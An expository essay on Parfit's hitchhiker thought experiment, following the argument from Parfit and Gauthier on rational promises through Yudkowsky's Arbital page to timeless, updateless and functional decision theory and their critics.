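# Parfit's Hitchhiker: Yudkowsky's Arbital page and the case for logical decision theory

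## Parfit's stranded driver and the earlier debate about rational promises

Parfit's hitchhiker is a thought experiment about a selfish traveller stranded in a desert. A passing driver who can tell when he is lying will take him home only if he will pay her a reward once they arrive. By then, paying would gain him nothing, so he would not pay. She can see this and drives on without him, although he would gladly have given the money for the ride.

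The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) described the case in *Reasons and Persons*, a book on ethics and personal identity, and decision theorists later adopted it. They study what an agent should choose, given what he believes and wants. Their basic quantity is expected utility, the sum of the values of an option's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Parfit gives the example of an act with a nine in ten chance of bringing its agent a benefit B and a one in ten chance of bringing him a loss twice as large. Its expected benefit is 9/10 × B − 1/10 × 2B, or 7/10 × B.

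### Two decision theories and Newcomb's problem

Most people in this debate agree that a rational agent maximizes expected utility in some sense. They disagree about which probabilities go into the sum. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the theory that one should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Its followers divide the world into states that the act cannot influence, give each state its probability, and ask how the act would turn out in each. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the theory that one should choose the act that, given what one already knows, would be the best news to learn one had done. Its followers weight each state by its probability on the supposition that they perform the act. If act A leads to outcome O₁ in state S₁, and so on up to Oₙ in Sₙ, the two sums are:

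- CDT: U(O₁) × P(S₁) + … + U(Oₙ) × P(Sₙ), where A has no influence on which state obtains
- EDT: U(O₁) × P(S₁ given A) + … + U(Oₙ) × P(Sₙ given A)

The difference does not matter for most decisions, but it matters in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960. A chooser faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she foresaw that he would take only that box, and left it empty if she foresaw that he would take both.

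Suppose he is 95% confident that she predicted correctly, the figure used in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. Under EDT, the opaque box alone is worth 0.95 × $1,000,000, or $950,000. Both boxes are worth 0.05 × $1,001,000 + 0.95 × $1,000, or $51,000, so a follower of EDT takes one box. A follower of CDT does not use the 95% figure, because nothing he does now can change whether the million is in the box. If p is his probability that it is there, the opaque box alone is worth $1,000,000 × p and both boxes are worth exactly $1,000 more, so he takes both.

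One-boxers point out that nearly everyone who took one box got a million, while nearly everyone who took two got a thousand. Two-boxers answer that the predictor gave the one-boxers better options. Business-class passengers are richer than economy passengers, but flying business class did not make them rich. Two-boxers also imagine a friend who has looked inside the opaque box. Whatever she saw, she would advise taking both, so the chooser already knows her advice. Philosophers have argued about this for over fifty years without settling it.

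The desert case is awkward for both theories. When the traveller decides whether to pay, the ride is over and he is safely home. Keeping his money then neither causes him to be back in the desert nor gives him evidence that he is, so under either theory he should keep it. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, traces this to a shared feature of the two theories, that the agent picks whatever is best at the time of decision.

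### What Parfit wrote

Parfit's own character is a driver, not a hitchhiker. His car breaks down as he crosses a desert at midnight. He stops the only other driver there, a stranger, and offers her "a great reward" to take him home. He cannot pay on the spot, so he promises to pay when they arrive. Parfit stipulates that the man is "transparent", meaning that he cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. The man also knows that he is "never self-denying", which means that he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Paying at home would be worse for him, so he knows that he would break his promise. The stranger therefore knows it too, and he spends the night in the desert.

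Parfit's passage is milder than current versions. He names no sum, the man loses only a night, and the stranger needs no skill at reading faces because the man gives himself away when he lies. Retellings such as Eliezer Yudkowsky's page *Parfit's Hitchhiker* added the $1,000 price, the threat of death in the desert and the expert face-reader.

Parfit considers whether the man could simply decide to keep the promise, since deciding to keep it would be better for him. Parfit answers that nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. To decide to pay, the man must believe that he will not always be never self-denying, and Parfit assumes that he would believe this only if it were true. If it were true, he would no longer be the person in the example.

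He also cannot use precommitment, which means binding himself in advance to an act he would otherwise not choose when the time came. As Greene explains, if the man had a drug or device that would force him to pay later, he would instead have to decide whether to use it while still in the desert, when he would gain by using it. Ordinary maximizing could then get him home. For Parfit's problem to arise, he must be free to keep the money or pay it once he is home. He must also care nothing for promises or gratitude, and the stranger must have no way to penalize refusal by as much as the reward.

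Parfit used the stranded driver to examine what he called the Self-interest Theory, on which each person has one supremely rational ultimate aim, that his own life go as well as possible for him. His first example was Kate, a writer whose strongest desire is that her books be good. She works herself into exhaustion and depression, but if she cared less about the books, her work would bore her and she would be even worse off. Someone who measures a good life by the fulfilment of desires can deny that Kate is doing anything worse for herself, and the driver example is meant for that reader. Parfit calls the theory "indirectly self-defeating" for people like Kate and the driver, because even if they never act against their interests, they do worse than they would with a different disposition.

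Parfit did not think that this refuted the self-interest theory. If the stranded man could make himself trustworthy, the theory would count it as irrational not to, because he will not get the ride if he stays as he is. Parfit compares him to a patient who is told by his doctor to move to a healthier climate, refuses, and dies. The advice was not at fault. If the man does make himself trustworthy, gets home and pays, the theory implies that his payment is irrational even though it was rational to make the change that led to it.

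Parfit saw nothing wrong with that combination, and he defended it with a case he named after Thomas Schelling, the theorist of bargaining and threats. A robber tells a man to open his safe or watch his children die one by one. The robber may well kill them all whatever the man does. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, so that neither threats nor torture can make him open the safe, and the robber can only flee. Parfit called this "rational irrationality" because on any plausible theory it was rational to take the drug, even though the man's actions under its influence are irrational.

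Parfit held that it would be rational for a selfish man to become someone who pays, but he did not conclude that paying is itself rational for that man. He allowed that there might be other grounds for thinking it rational to keep a promise when doing so is worse for us, but he denied that a belief's usefulness shows that it is true. Suppose the Self-interest Theory implies that we should get ourselves to believe that keeping such promises is rational. If the theory is true, that belief is false, because the theory also implies that keeping them is irrational. If the theory is false, its implications about what we should believe give the belief no support.

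### Gauthier's alternative

David Gauthier thought that the payer could be rational throughout. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he tried to show that it is rational to honour agreements even when one knows that doing so will leave one worse off overall. Mintoff divides the project into two parts: an account of what rational bargainers would agree to, and an argument that it is rational to do one's part when others are cooperative enough and know enough about how everyone is disposed to behave. The stranded man is a problem for the second part. Gauthier posed this problem in *Assure and Threaten* (1994) with a story from David Hume. One farmer's crops ripen next week and his neighbour's a week later. The neighbour will help if he expects help in return. But once the first harvest is in, returning the favour would only be a burden to the first farmer. If his neighbour can foresee this, the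 first farmer will harvest alone.

Gauthier's solution was to apply the test of self-interest to dispositions instead of acts. A disposition is rational if having it gives the agent the best prospects, and an act is rational if it results from such a disposition. He argued that most people are too "translucent" to pass for trustworthy while planning to cheat, so they do better by being trustworthy. It follows that they act rationally when they keep their word, even when they know it will leave them worse off, as the man who pays at his front door does.

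Parfit gave his counterexample, which concerns threats, in 1984 and returned to it at length in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001). Two people share a desert island, and neither can deceive the other. One becomes a threat-fulfiller, who carries out his threats however much this harms him, and tries to enslave the other with a bomb that could destroy the island. The other man's best hope is to become a threat-ignorer, since no threat-fulfiller would knowingly threaten someone who will not give in. He does so, which is a reasonable risk to take. The bomber then has a lapse of memory and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The threat-ignorer's new disposition leads him to refuse, and they both die. By Gauthier's test the refusal was rational. Parfit thought it plainly irrational, because it was disastrous for the man who refused and better for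 no one.

Gauthier at first accepted the result. "We are unmoved," he wrote in *Morals by Agreement*. In 1984 he had taken a similar position on nuclear deterrence, endorsing carrying out a ruinous threat after it had failed to deter. He argued that the agent had a reason to carry it out because the expected utility of her policy had depended on her willingness to do so. Parfit replied, "So what?" Her prospects may once have depended on that willingness, but he saw no reason for her to stay faithful to it afterwards.

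Gauthier later narrowed his theory. According to MacIntosh, in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, the 1984 theory supported both keeping assurances and carrying out failed threats, while the 1994 theory supported only keeping assurances. Under the revised principle that Parfit discusses, it is rational to act on a disposition only if one still has reason to believe that acquiring it made one's life go better. The islander can therefore rationally hand over the coconut, because he has just learned that his disposition is about to kill him. The stranded man should still pay, because he would not have got home without acquiring his disposition.

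This looks like the answer Gauthier needed, but Parfit attacked it by changing the island example. Suppose that ignoring threats saved the islander's life some time ago, and that a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Acquiring the disposition did make his life go better, so on the revised principle he should refuse to hand over the coconut and die within reach of rescue. One could repair the principle by asking whether the disposition is good for him when he acts, but it would then no longer support keeping the driver's promise. Trustworthiness helps people while they are negotiating. Once the other side has done its part, it is only a disadvantage unless a new bargain is under way, so the driver at his front door would do best to lose it just long enough to keep his money.

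This seems decisive as an objection to Gauthier's general principle, but it is less clear how much it proves about the desert case. The coconut case requires an accident, in which the bomber forgets whom he is dealing with. In the desert, the stranger reads the man correctly, and a man who would pay gets home. One can agree that a useful disposition sometimes leads to irrational acts and still doubt that all the disadvantageous acts it leads to are irrational.

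In another argument, against the philosopher David Lewis, Gauthier denied that an act necessary to a rational policy could itself be irrational. Lewis held that it could be rational to intend to retaliate but irrational to do it. Parfit answered that the policy requires only the intention or the disposition, and that the acts that follow are "merely the unwelcome side-effects". If Parfit is right, the stranded man gets his ride because he is disposed to pay, and the payment itself contributes nothing.

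Greene gives a reason to question that last step. Parfit describes the man's transparency in terms of detectable beliefs, and Gauthier in terms of detectable dispositions, but the stranger cares about either only as evidence of whether he will pay. If she thinks he sincerely means to pay but will change his mind at home, she drives on. Greene concludes that being transparent is just being reliably predictable, which makes the case a relative of Newcomb's problem. This also ties the payment to the rescue more closely than the term "side-effect" suggests, because almost everyone she rescues pays. That does not settle the matter, since two-boxers accept an equally close tie between choice and prediction and still take both boxes.

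Gauthier and Parfit also disagreed about whether rationality should be good for those who have it. Gauthier objected that if the Self-interest Theory is right, being rational can be a curse. Parfit thought any good theory must allow for this. A demon might reward people for false beliefs, and Gauthier conceded that the reward would not make the beliefs true. Greene sides with Gauthier on this question. He expects rational people to do better than irrational people whose beliefs are equally accurate, and where they predictably do worse, he blames the theory of rationality. Parfit's position also has present-day defenders. Both sides agree that the man in the desert would be better off as someone who pays, but they disagree about whether that makes it rational for him to pay once he is home.

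## From the first forum posts to the Arbital page, 2009 to 2016

In 2009, Eliezer Yudkowsky used Parfit's stranded man as an argument against causal decision theory. Yudkowsky worked on the safety of future AI at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and had started the forum LessWrong that February. In his post *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*, a traveller is about to die of thirst when a car pulls up. The driver is Paul Ekman, a real psychologist who studied microexpressions, the brief facial movements that can give a liar away. Ekman will drive him to town if the traveller will pay him $100 from a cash machine there. Both men are perfectly selfish. The traveller says yes, but Ekman sees that he is lying and drives off.

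Parfit thought that the theory that told the man not to pay could be true even though following it left him stranded. Yudkowsky thought the theory was at fault, and pointed out that an agent who could rewrite his own decision procedure, and who expected to meet such drivers, would soon stop following CDT. He was thinking about AI systems that could rewrite themselves in this way, so he wanted a theory that its followers would have no reason to abandon, and that would tell them to pay without their having to bind themselves first.

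Yudkowsky may not have been the first to connect the two literatures. Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) contains a version of Newcomb's problem with a transparent second box, which closely resembles Parfit's Hitchhiker. Yudkowsky's post credits Drescher with that problem but not with the hitchhiker. This suggests that he did not learn of the hitchhiker from Drescher, though Drescher may have used it.

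### Timeless and updateless decision theory

Yudkowsky summarized his own theory, timeless decision theory (TDT), in one sentence in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), saying that an agent should choose as though he controls the logical output of the computation that makes his decision. Two machines that run the same program on the same input get the same result, even though neither affects the other. A TDT agent treats his decision as the result of such a program. When he asks what would happen if he chose differently, he imagines a different result everywhere it appears, including in the head of anyone who has correctly worked it out in advance.

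Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, set this out with causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. An ordinary diagram of Newcomb's problem has no arrow from the chooser's act to the prediction, because the prediction came first. Yudkowsky added a node for the output of the chooser's computation, with arrows to both the act and the prediction. A CDT agent imagines changing the act and recalculates its effects. A TDT agent imagines changing the computation's output instead, so when he imagines taking one box, he also imagines that this was predicted and that the box contains the million.

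Yudkowsky used a medical example to distinguish TDT from evidential decision theory (EDT), since both recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem. In his example, most people who chew gum die of throat abscesses, but only because one gene causes both the chewing and the abscesses. Gum protects the throat. Among carriers of the gene, 89% of chewers die, compared with 99% of non-chewers. Among everyone else, the figures are 8% and 11%. EDT seems to advise against chewing because the decision to chew suggests that one has the gene, whereas TDT and CDT both recommend chewing.

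Yudkowsky thought precommitment distinguished Newcomb's problem from the chewing gum problem. A follower of CDT who could irrevocably resolve to take one box before the predictor examined him would do so, because his resolution would cause the predictor to put the million in that box. He would have no such reason to resolve never to chew gum, because his resolution could not remove the gene. Parfit's Hitchhiker is like Newcomb's problem in this respect, since a man stranded in the desert would gladly resolve to pay.

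One problem Yudkowsky could not solve in 2009 was counterfactual mugging. *Timeline of decision theory*, a chronology that Issa Rice started, traces it to a post by Vladimir Nesov that March. Omega, an honest and highly accurate predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $1,000. On tails it gives him $1,000,000, but only if it predicted that he would pay on heads. The coin has come up heads, and Omega asks for the money. Yudkowsky was sure that the agent should pay, because anyone who expected many such offers would want to be someone who pays. But he had no general theory under which the agent should pay even after learning that he had lost the toss and could not get the million.

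Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, proposed a procedure that does give it. Dai describes the agent as a program that receives all its memories and sensations as input and must return an output. For each way the world might be, the agent considers what would happen if it returned each possible output for this input, and weights the results by the probabilities it started with. It does not update those probabilities on what it observes. It uses its observations to identify which input it is choosing an output for. It can ignore worlds that its choice doesn't affect, but it does not discard a world just because it now knows that it is not in that world.

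In Dai's version of the mugging, the agent starts with $100. If a coin lands heads, Omega asks for all of it. If the coin lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. If the prediction is reliable, an agent who would pay ends up with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while an agent who would refuse keeps $100 either way. Dai's agent therefore pays even after seeing heads. His idea became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). In the 2009 version, the agent chose an output for one input at a time. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Dai changed this in February 2010 so that the agent chooses a whole policy, a rule that assigns an action to every observation it might make.

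In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) divide UDT into two separable ideas. One is to select policies instead of acts, which they trace to Gauthier's 1994 paper on assurances and threats. The other is to imagine changing the output of an algorithm instead of a physical act, which they credit to Yudkowsky and, independently, to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. They argue for policies on the grounds that an agent who selects policies can always choose one that makes full use of his observations. An agent who updates first cannot always imitate one who selects policies, so he has fewer ways to do well. The same year, Daniel Hintze's *Problem Class Dominance in Predictive Dilemmas* compared CDT, EDT, TDT and the 2010 version of UDT, with Parfit's hitchhiker as one of the test cases.

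### The page and its stipulations

Yudkowsky returned to the hitchhiker on Arbital, a website meant as a successor to Wikipedia. He last edited *Parfit's Hitchhiker* on 5 August 2016. The Arbital project ended in 2017, and in February 2025 the LessWrong team and MIRI moved its public pages to LessWrong, as the team explained in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*. LessWrong also has an older wiki entry titled *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, which still uses the $100 version.

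The Arbital page keeps most of the 2009 story, including Ekman, but raises the fare to $1,000, the smaller sum in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky notes that the case closely resembles the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes if the traveller values his life at $1,000,000. The driver does not want the trouble of taking a defaulter to small claims court, so he offers no contract and, instead of asking for a promise, asks only whether the traveller can honestly say that he will pay. Yudkowsky then asks the reader, "Would you survive?"

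Most readers would pay the driver because they keep their word. Yudkowsky grants this in a footnote and asks whether they would still survive if they were ideally selfish and followed what they take to be the correct principle of rational choice. This assumption removes any motive to pay except what the traveller's decision theory gives him, so the case tests that theory rather than his character.

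This changes Parfit's question slightly. In Parfit's example, a man who paid would no longer fit the description of the man. Yudkowsky leaves open which principle the man should use to choose, and asks what happens to people who follow each candidate principle. On the Arbital page, a man who pays can still be selfish, because selfishness describes what he wants. The dispute is over how someone with those wants should choose.

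Yudkowsky's central claim is that the output of the traveller's algorithm in the city determines both whether he pays and what he knows in the desert about whether he will pay. He cannot keep that knowledge from showing on his face. The older LessWrong entry adds that the traveller models his future decision procedure while talking to the driver, Ekman, to find out what he will do in town. If the procedure returns "pay", so does the model, and he can truthfully say that he will pay. If it returns "refuse", both he and Ekman find that out.

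The claim depends on the traveller knowing himself well. A man who sincerely expected to pay but changed his mind at the cash machine would get the ride and keep his money. Yudkowsky tries to prevent this by having the driver ask further questions, such as whether the traveller has really thought it through, or is trying to think one thing now while knowing that he will think another in the city. These questions help against wishful thinking and half-deliberate self-deception. But an honest mistake about what he will do would not show on his face, so the argument works only if he seldom or never makes one.

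Arbital's companion page, *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, also considers an objection that a defender of CDT could make, that an ideal agent would control his own face. If the traveller could set his expression at will, he could use it to influence the driver causally, and a follower of CDT would do so. The reply is that real people are not good enough at deception for this, so their faces do depend on what they will later do, and a decision theory should be able to handle this.

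Yudkowsky prefers this driver to Omega, whom he calls an "alien philosopher-troll", because the driver has a motive that anyone can understand. Two-boxers often complain that Newcomb's predictor has decided to reward irrational people. This is harder to say of Ekman, who wants $1,000 and doesn't care how his passengers reason. He would take anyone who would pay, whether honest, superstitious or a follower of TDT. Arbital's introduction contrasts this with an imaginary being who hits followers of CDT on the head with a sledgehammer whatever they choose. Their injuries would have no bearing on the merits of CDT. The desert is a fairer test than the sledgehammer, but it does not refute the two-boxer, who can accept that the driver is reasonable and still ask what the traveller gains by paying him afterwards.

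### How each theory reaches its verdict

Yudkowsky reasons backwards from the city. Once there, a follower of CDT would refuse to pay, because refusing cannot put him back in the desert. He can foresee this before the ride, so he cannot honestly say he will pay, and the driver leaves him to die.

A follower of EDT also dies in the desert, although he gets the million in Newcomb's problem. There he cannot see into the box, but in the city he already knows that he has survived, so paying would be no further good news. According to Arbital's introduction, if he noticed himself refusing, he would conclude that the driver had misread his face, not that he was still in the desert. Because he foresees this refusal while still in the desert, he cannot convincingly promise to pay, and the driver leaves him. The case matters to Yudkowsky's larger argument because Newcomb's problem can leave the impression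 that one must follow EDT to get the money, whereas here neither standard theory gives the hitchhiker the disposition to pay that would save him.

The TDT agent survives, and Yudkowsky adds that he does so "even without the updateless feature". Such an agent takes into account that he has reached the city, yet he still counts death in the desert as a consequence of refusing. Arbital's introduction explains how with a diagram. The agent's algorithm has some output for the case where he sees the city. Arrows run from that output to his act at the cash machine and to the driver's earlier prediction, and from the prediction to the driver's choice to take him or leave him. To evaluate refusal, the agent sets the output to "refuse", leaves everything upstream of it unchanged, and traces the effects. The driver then predicts refusal and leaves him in the desert, where he dies.

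His arrival in the city is one of the things that depend on that output, so it changes with the others. Similarly, a woman in a lit room can say that it would be dark if she had not pressed the switch, without doubting that the light is on. Followers of CDT reason this way about everything their acts cause. The TDT agent also reasons this way about things that depend on his computation, even when they happened before he acted.

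Some readers will still think the hitchhiker is deluded, because he is already in the city and will not vanish into the desert if he walks away from the cash machine. Arbital's introduction replies that he does not believe he would vanish. He has a rule for imagining what would follow if his algorithm had a different output, and there are no other worlds we could inspect to find that rule false. Calling the rule irrational because it differs from the causal rule assumes what CDT's defenders need to prove. The introduction also argues that the causal rule is itself odd. A voter who follows it imagines that his algorithm returns "stay at home" while identical algorithms in other voters return "vote", which is like imagining that 91 is sometimes prime and sometimes composite.

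This seems a fair answer to the charge of false belief. It shows that the traveller can use the TDT rule without being mistaken about where he is, but not that he should use it. The verdict also depends on how one draws the diagram. If the traveller treats "I am in the city" as a fixed background fact, he loses nothing by refusing to pay, and he keeps the money. Arbital's introduction says that nobody has a general method for building diagrams that include logical facts, and Soares and Fallenstein report the same difficulty for UDT.

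The UDT agent also pays, but without having to reconsider his arrival. He compares policies as they looked before he had observed anything. If his policy is to pay on seeing the city, he lives and loses $1,000, but if it is to refuse, the driver leaves him to die. Paying is still the better policy after he reaches town, because he doesn't use his arrival as a reason to exclude the outcome in which he dies from the comparison. He uses the sight of the city only to determine which part of the policy to carry out.

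TDT and UDT disagree about counterfactual mugging. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, a TDT agent who imagines refusing to pay can also imagine never reaching the city, because his arrival depends on what his algorithm returns there. Omega's coin does not depend on his algorithm, so it stays on heads whether he imagines paying or refusing. On heads he can only lose $1,000, so he refuses. The UDT agent still gives tails the 50% probability it had before the toss, so he pays.

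Paying the driver is therefore easier to justify than paying Omega. The traveller at the cash machine has already received the ride he is paying for, and he would not have received it if he were going to refuse to pay. The man who pays Omega after heads never gets anything for his money, and his only reason for paying is that he would have won had the coin landed the other way. Someone who finds that absurd can reject UDT's answer to the mugging and still accept TDT's argument for paying the driver.

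## The formal argument of 2017 and the gap in it

The year after he last edited the Arbital page, Yudkowsky restated its argument with formulas in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017). Under functional decision theory (FDT), which the paper proposes, an agent should treat his decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would lead to the best outcome. The paper's hitchhiker faces the same $1,000 fare as on the Arbital page, but here the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy, and being left to die would be as bad for the hitchhiker as losing $1,000,000.

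### What each theory varies

Yudkowsky and Soares write all three theories as rules for maximizing an expected value, E. Let V be the utility of the outcome, x what the agent has observed, and A an act he is considering. He should choose the A that makes the following as large as possible:

- EDT: E(V given Obs = x and Act = A)
- CDT: E(V given Obs = x and do(Act = A))
- FDT: E(V given do(FDT(P, G, x) = A))

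EDT conditions on the act. The "do" operator in the other two formulas comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The operator sets one variable directly, recalculates everything that depends on it according to a graph G, and leaves the rest unchanged. In CDT that variable is the agent's physical act, and in FDT it is the output that the agent's decision function returns when given the agent's probabilities P, the graph G and the observation x.

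As in UDT, the observation only determines which output to vary and does not rule out any outcomes. This is because his function's output on seeing the city and its output on seeing sand are separate variables.

FDT's graph has to represent more than causal relations. Yudkowsky and Soares call the wider relation subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both depends subjunctively on that function. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the universe both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. An agent and a predictor who has an accurate model of him are related in the same way. Two calculators that merely happen to be pink have no such connection between their colours, and FDT ignores correlations of that kind. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who copies down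 a calculator's answer would have written something else if the calculator had shown something else.

### The sum in the desert and the sum in the city

The paper treats the hitchhiker only in words, but the numbers are easy to supply. Suppose the driver rescues a traveller who would pay with probability a, and one who would refuse with probability b. Let L be the loss from dying and c the fare. Before the driver arrives, the two policies have these expected values:

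- Pay: −a·c − (1 − a)·L
- Refuse: −(1 − b)·L

Paying is the better policy when (a − b)·L > a·c, that is, when the increased chance of rescue is worth more than the fare he expects to pay. With 99% accuracy, a is 0.99 and b is 0.01. The payer expects to lose 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,990. The refuser expects to lose 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000.

The driver does not have to be nearly this accurate. If she is equally accurate about payers and refusers, paying is the better policy as long as her accuracy is above about 50.03%. If she rescues 99% of payers, refusing is better only if she also rescues more than about 98.9% of refusers.

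Once the traveller is in the city, he will live whatever he does next, so paying is worth −$1,000 and refusing is worth $0. The formulas for EDT and CDT both give these figures because both include his observation that he has arrived. FDT's formula gives the figures from the desert. Both calculations are arithmetically correct, but the two sides disagree about which one should guide him at the cash machine.

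### Open boxes and the case for paying

Yudkowsky and Soares pair the hitchhiker with the transparent Newcomb problem, which they take from Drescher. The agent can see inside both boxes, and box A holds $1,000. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in box B only if she predicted that the agent would take only box B on seeing both boxes full. He sees that both are full. Under both CDT and EDT, he should take both boxes, for $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000.

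Under FDT, he should leave the $1,000. If q is the probability that he would take both boxes on finding B empty, and the predictor is 99% accurate, one-boxing is worth $990,000 + $10q and two-boxing $10,010 + $990q. (The paper misprints the $10,010 as "$110,00".) An agent who finds B empty has no reason to leave the $1,000, so q should be 1, which makes one-boxing worth about $990,010 and two-boxing $11,000.

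These are the hitchhiker's figures with $1,001,000 added to each. Being rescued and paying corresponds to leaving the $1,000 beside a full box, and dying in the desert corresponds to finding the box empty and taking the $1,000. The difference between the policies is $979,010 in both problems.

Yet many people would pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect the framing is responsible. The vivid detail in the box problem is the money left behind, while in the hitchhiker problem it is death in the desert. A hitchhiker who refuses to pay also betrays the driver who saved his life. They conclude that intuitions this sensitive to presentation deserve little trust.

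That seems right, but it also weakens the appeal of the hitchhiker case. If people want to pay because cheating a rescuer is shabby, their intuition isn't about the ideally selfish traveller. The equivalence between the problems also doesn't determine which intuition to give up, so someone who is sure about taking both boxes can conclude that the selfish traveller should keep his money.

Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need other arguments, and one of them starts from precommitment. Followers of CDT and EDT would bind themselves to leave the $1,000 if they knew about the problem in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had. Binding takes foresight and can cost money, whereas a follower of FDT acts as he would have bound himself to act. They also repeat Yudkowsky's earlier complaint that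 CDT's followers would have reason to abandon it. Some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept this and hold that it can be rational to be inconsistent over time. Parfit had already refused to infer that paying is rational from the fact that it is rational to become someone who pays, so the precommitment argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who agrees with him.

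Another argument starts from a view common among economists, that a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something. A follower of EDT facing the open boxes would pay for a blindfold, because without it he will take both boxes and the predictor will have foreseen this. Similarly, in the desert case, he would authorize the payment if he had to decide without knowing whether he had reached the city, since paying would be good evidence that the driver had saved him. Once he knows he is safe, he refuses. This is awkward for EDT but not for CDT, whose followers take both boxes with or without a blindfold.

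Yudkowsky and Soares think both arguments get their force from a third, that FDT's followers end up with more utility. A main subject of the later dispute was whether that is the right test of a theory.

### Which part of the theory the hitchhiker needs

FDT departs from CDT in two ways. Its followers do not rule out outcomes on the basis of what they see, and they count logical dependence as well as causal dependence. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) separates the two. In its graphs, each ordinary variable has a companion variable that determines how it behaves. The companion of the agent's decision is his decision rule, and an accurate prediction depends on that rule.

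An "updateful" agent chooses an act and conditions on what he sees, while an "updateless" agent, like Dai's, chooses a decision rule without conditioning on what he sees. Either kind of agent can calculate evidentially, causally or functionally, which makes six theories. MacDermott and colleagues compare them on both versions of Newcomb's problem and on a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one agent. Each copy gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

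| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Dilemma with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Updateful FDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

The hitchhiker problem belongs with the transparent boxes, where every updateless theory does well and every updateful one does badly. Logical dependence matters in the last column because neither copy's rule causes the other's. In the hitchhiker problem, however, the traveller's disposition shows in his face through ordinary causes, and the driver can see it. Paying is therefore already the right choice under a causal theory that evaluates the traveller's rule from the desert.

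The case is therefore better evidence for updatelessness than for LDT in particular. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. Abram Demski, who defends FDT, says in a comment on MacAskill (2019), *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, that in single-player problems UDT does much of what FDT is meant to achieve without any reasoning about logical impossibilities.

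A supporter of LDT can reply that updateless CDT recommends the rule that would have been best to have before meeting the driver, but the traveller can no longer change what she saw, so he needs a reason to follow that rule now. FDT gives him one by treating the output he is choosing at the cash machine as the same one the driver detected in the desert. Logical dependence also lets Arbital's TDT agent pay without being fully updateless. Still, anyone who already accepts updatelessness can pay the driver without appealing to logical dependence.

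### Supposing that a function has a different output

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge the main weakness of FDT. If a decision function returns "pay" on some input, it does so as necessarily as 6288 + 1048 equals 7336. A traveller with that function who considers refusing must therefore suppose something mathematically impossible, and nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason from such a supposition.

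Yudkowsky and Soares first write FDT with an operator called "true", which would revise the agent's probabilities as if some logical sentence were true, but they admit that it is unclear how to define it. Their official formula avoids the operator by taking the graph G as given. However, constructing G requires knowing how everything else would vary with the function's output, which raises the same difficulty. Pearl explained how to work out causal structure from observation and experiment, but nobody has a comparable method for logical facts, as Arbital's introduction had already admitted. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

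Schwarz, a philosopher who had refereed the paper for a journal, explains in his 2018 blog post *On Functional Decision Theory* why this is hard. In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians suppose something false and accept whatever follows. By that standard, it is true that if FDT recommended refusing, the driver would have left the traveller in the desert, but it is equally true that she would have rescued him and given him a million dollars.

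Schwarz also doubts that the agent's revised beliefs would still obey the laws of probability. The agent would presumably stay certain of the axioms of arithmetic, which entail that his supposition is false. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a theorem of Joyce's, which derives expected-utility maximization from constraints on preferences and beliefs, applies to FDT as well as CDT, but Schwarz points out that the theorem requires coherent probabilities. He also asks whether the function's outputs in other problems stay fixed when the agent supposes a different output in this one. If they don't, FDT could recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in another problem.

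MacAskill, a philosopher, adds that the closest world in which a sum comes out differently might have no atoms, and would then be useless for comparing paying with refusing. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* objects instead that FDT does not specify what else would change if a mathematical fact were different, although logicians can model impossible suppositions.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures even though a false conjecture is as impossible as a false sum. This comparison seems weakest for the hitchhiker. Mathematicians reason this way while they don't know the answer. The hitchhiker got his ride because he knew in the desert what he would do, so at the cash machine he has to suppose that something he already knows is false.

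They also argue that CDT is no better off in a deterministic world, where an agent can take only one act but must still imagine taking others. Schwarz denies that CDT requires anyone to imagine the impossible. When a man considers taking one box, he can imagine that his decision procedure recommended it.

Schwarz suggests a similar supposition for FDT: "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". This could be true, since some possible agents choose A. Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a close variant, in which the agent asks what would happen if he used a different decision function. They objected that a predictor who had modelled his actual function would still predict its actual output, unless the agent also supposed that this output was different.

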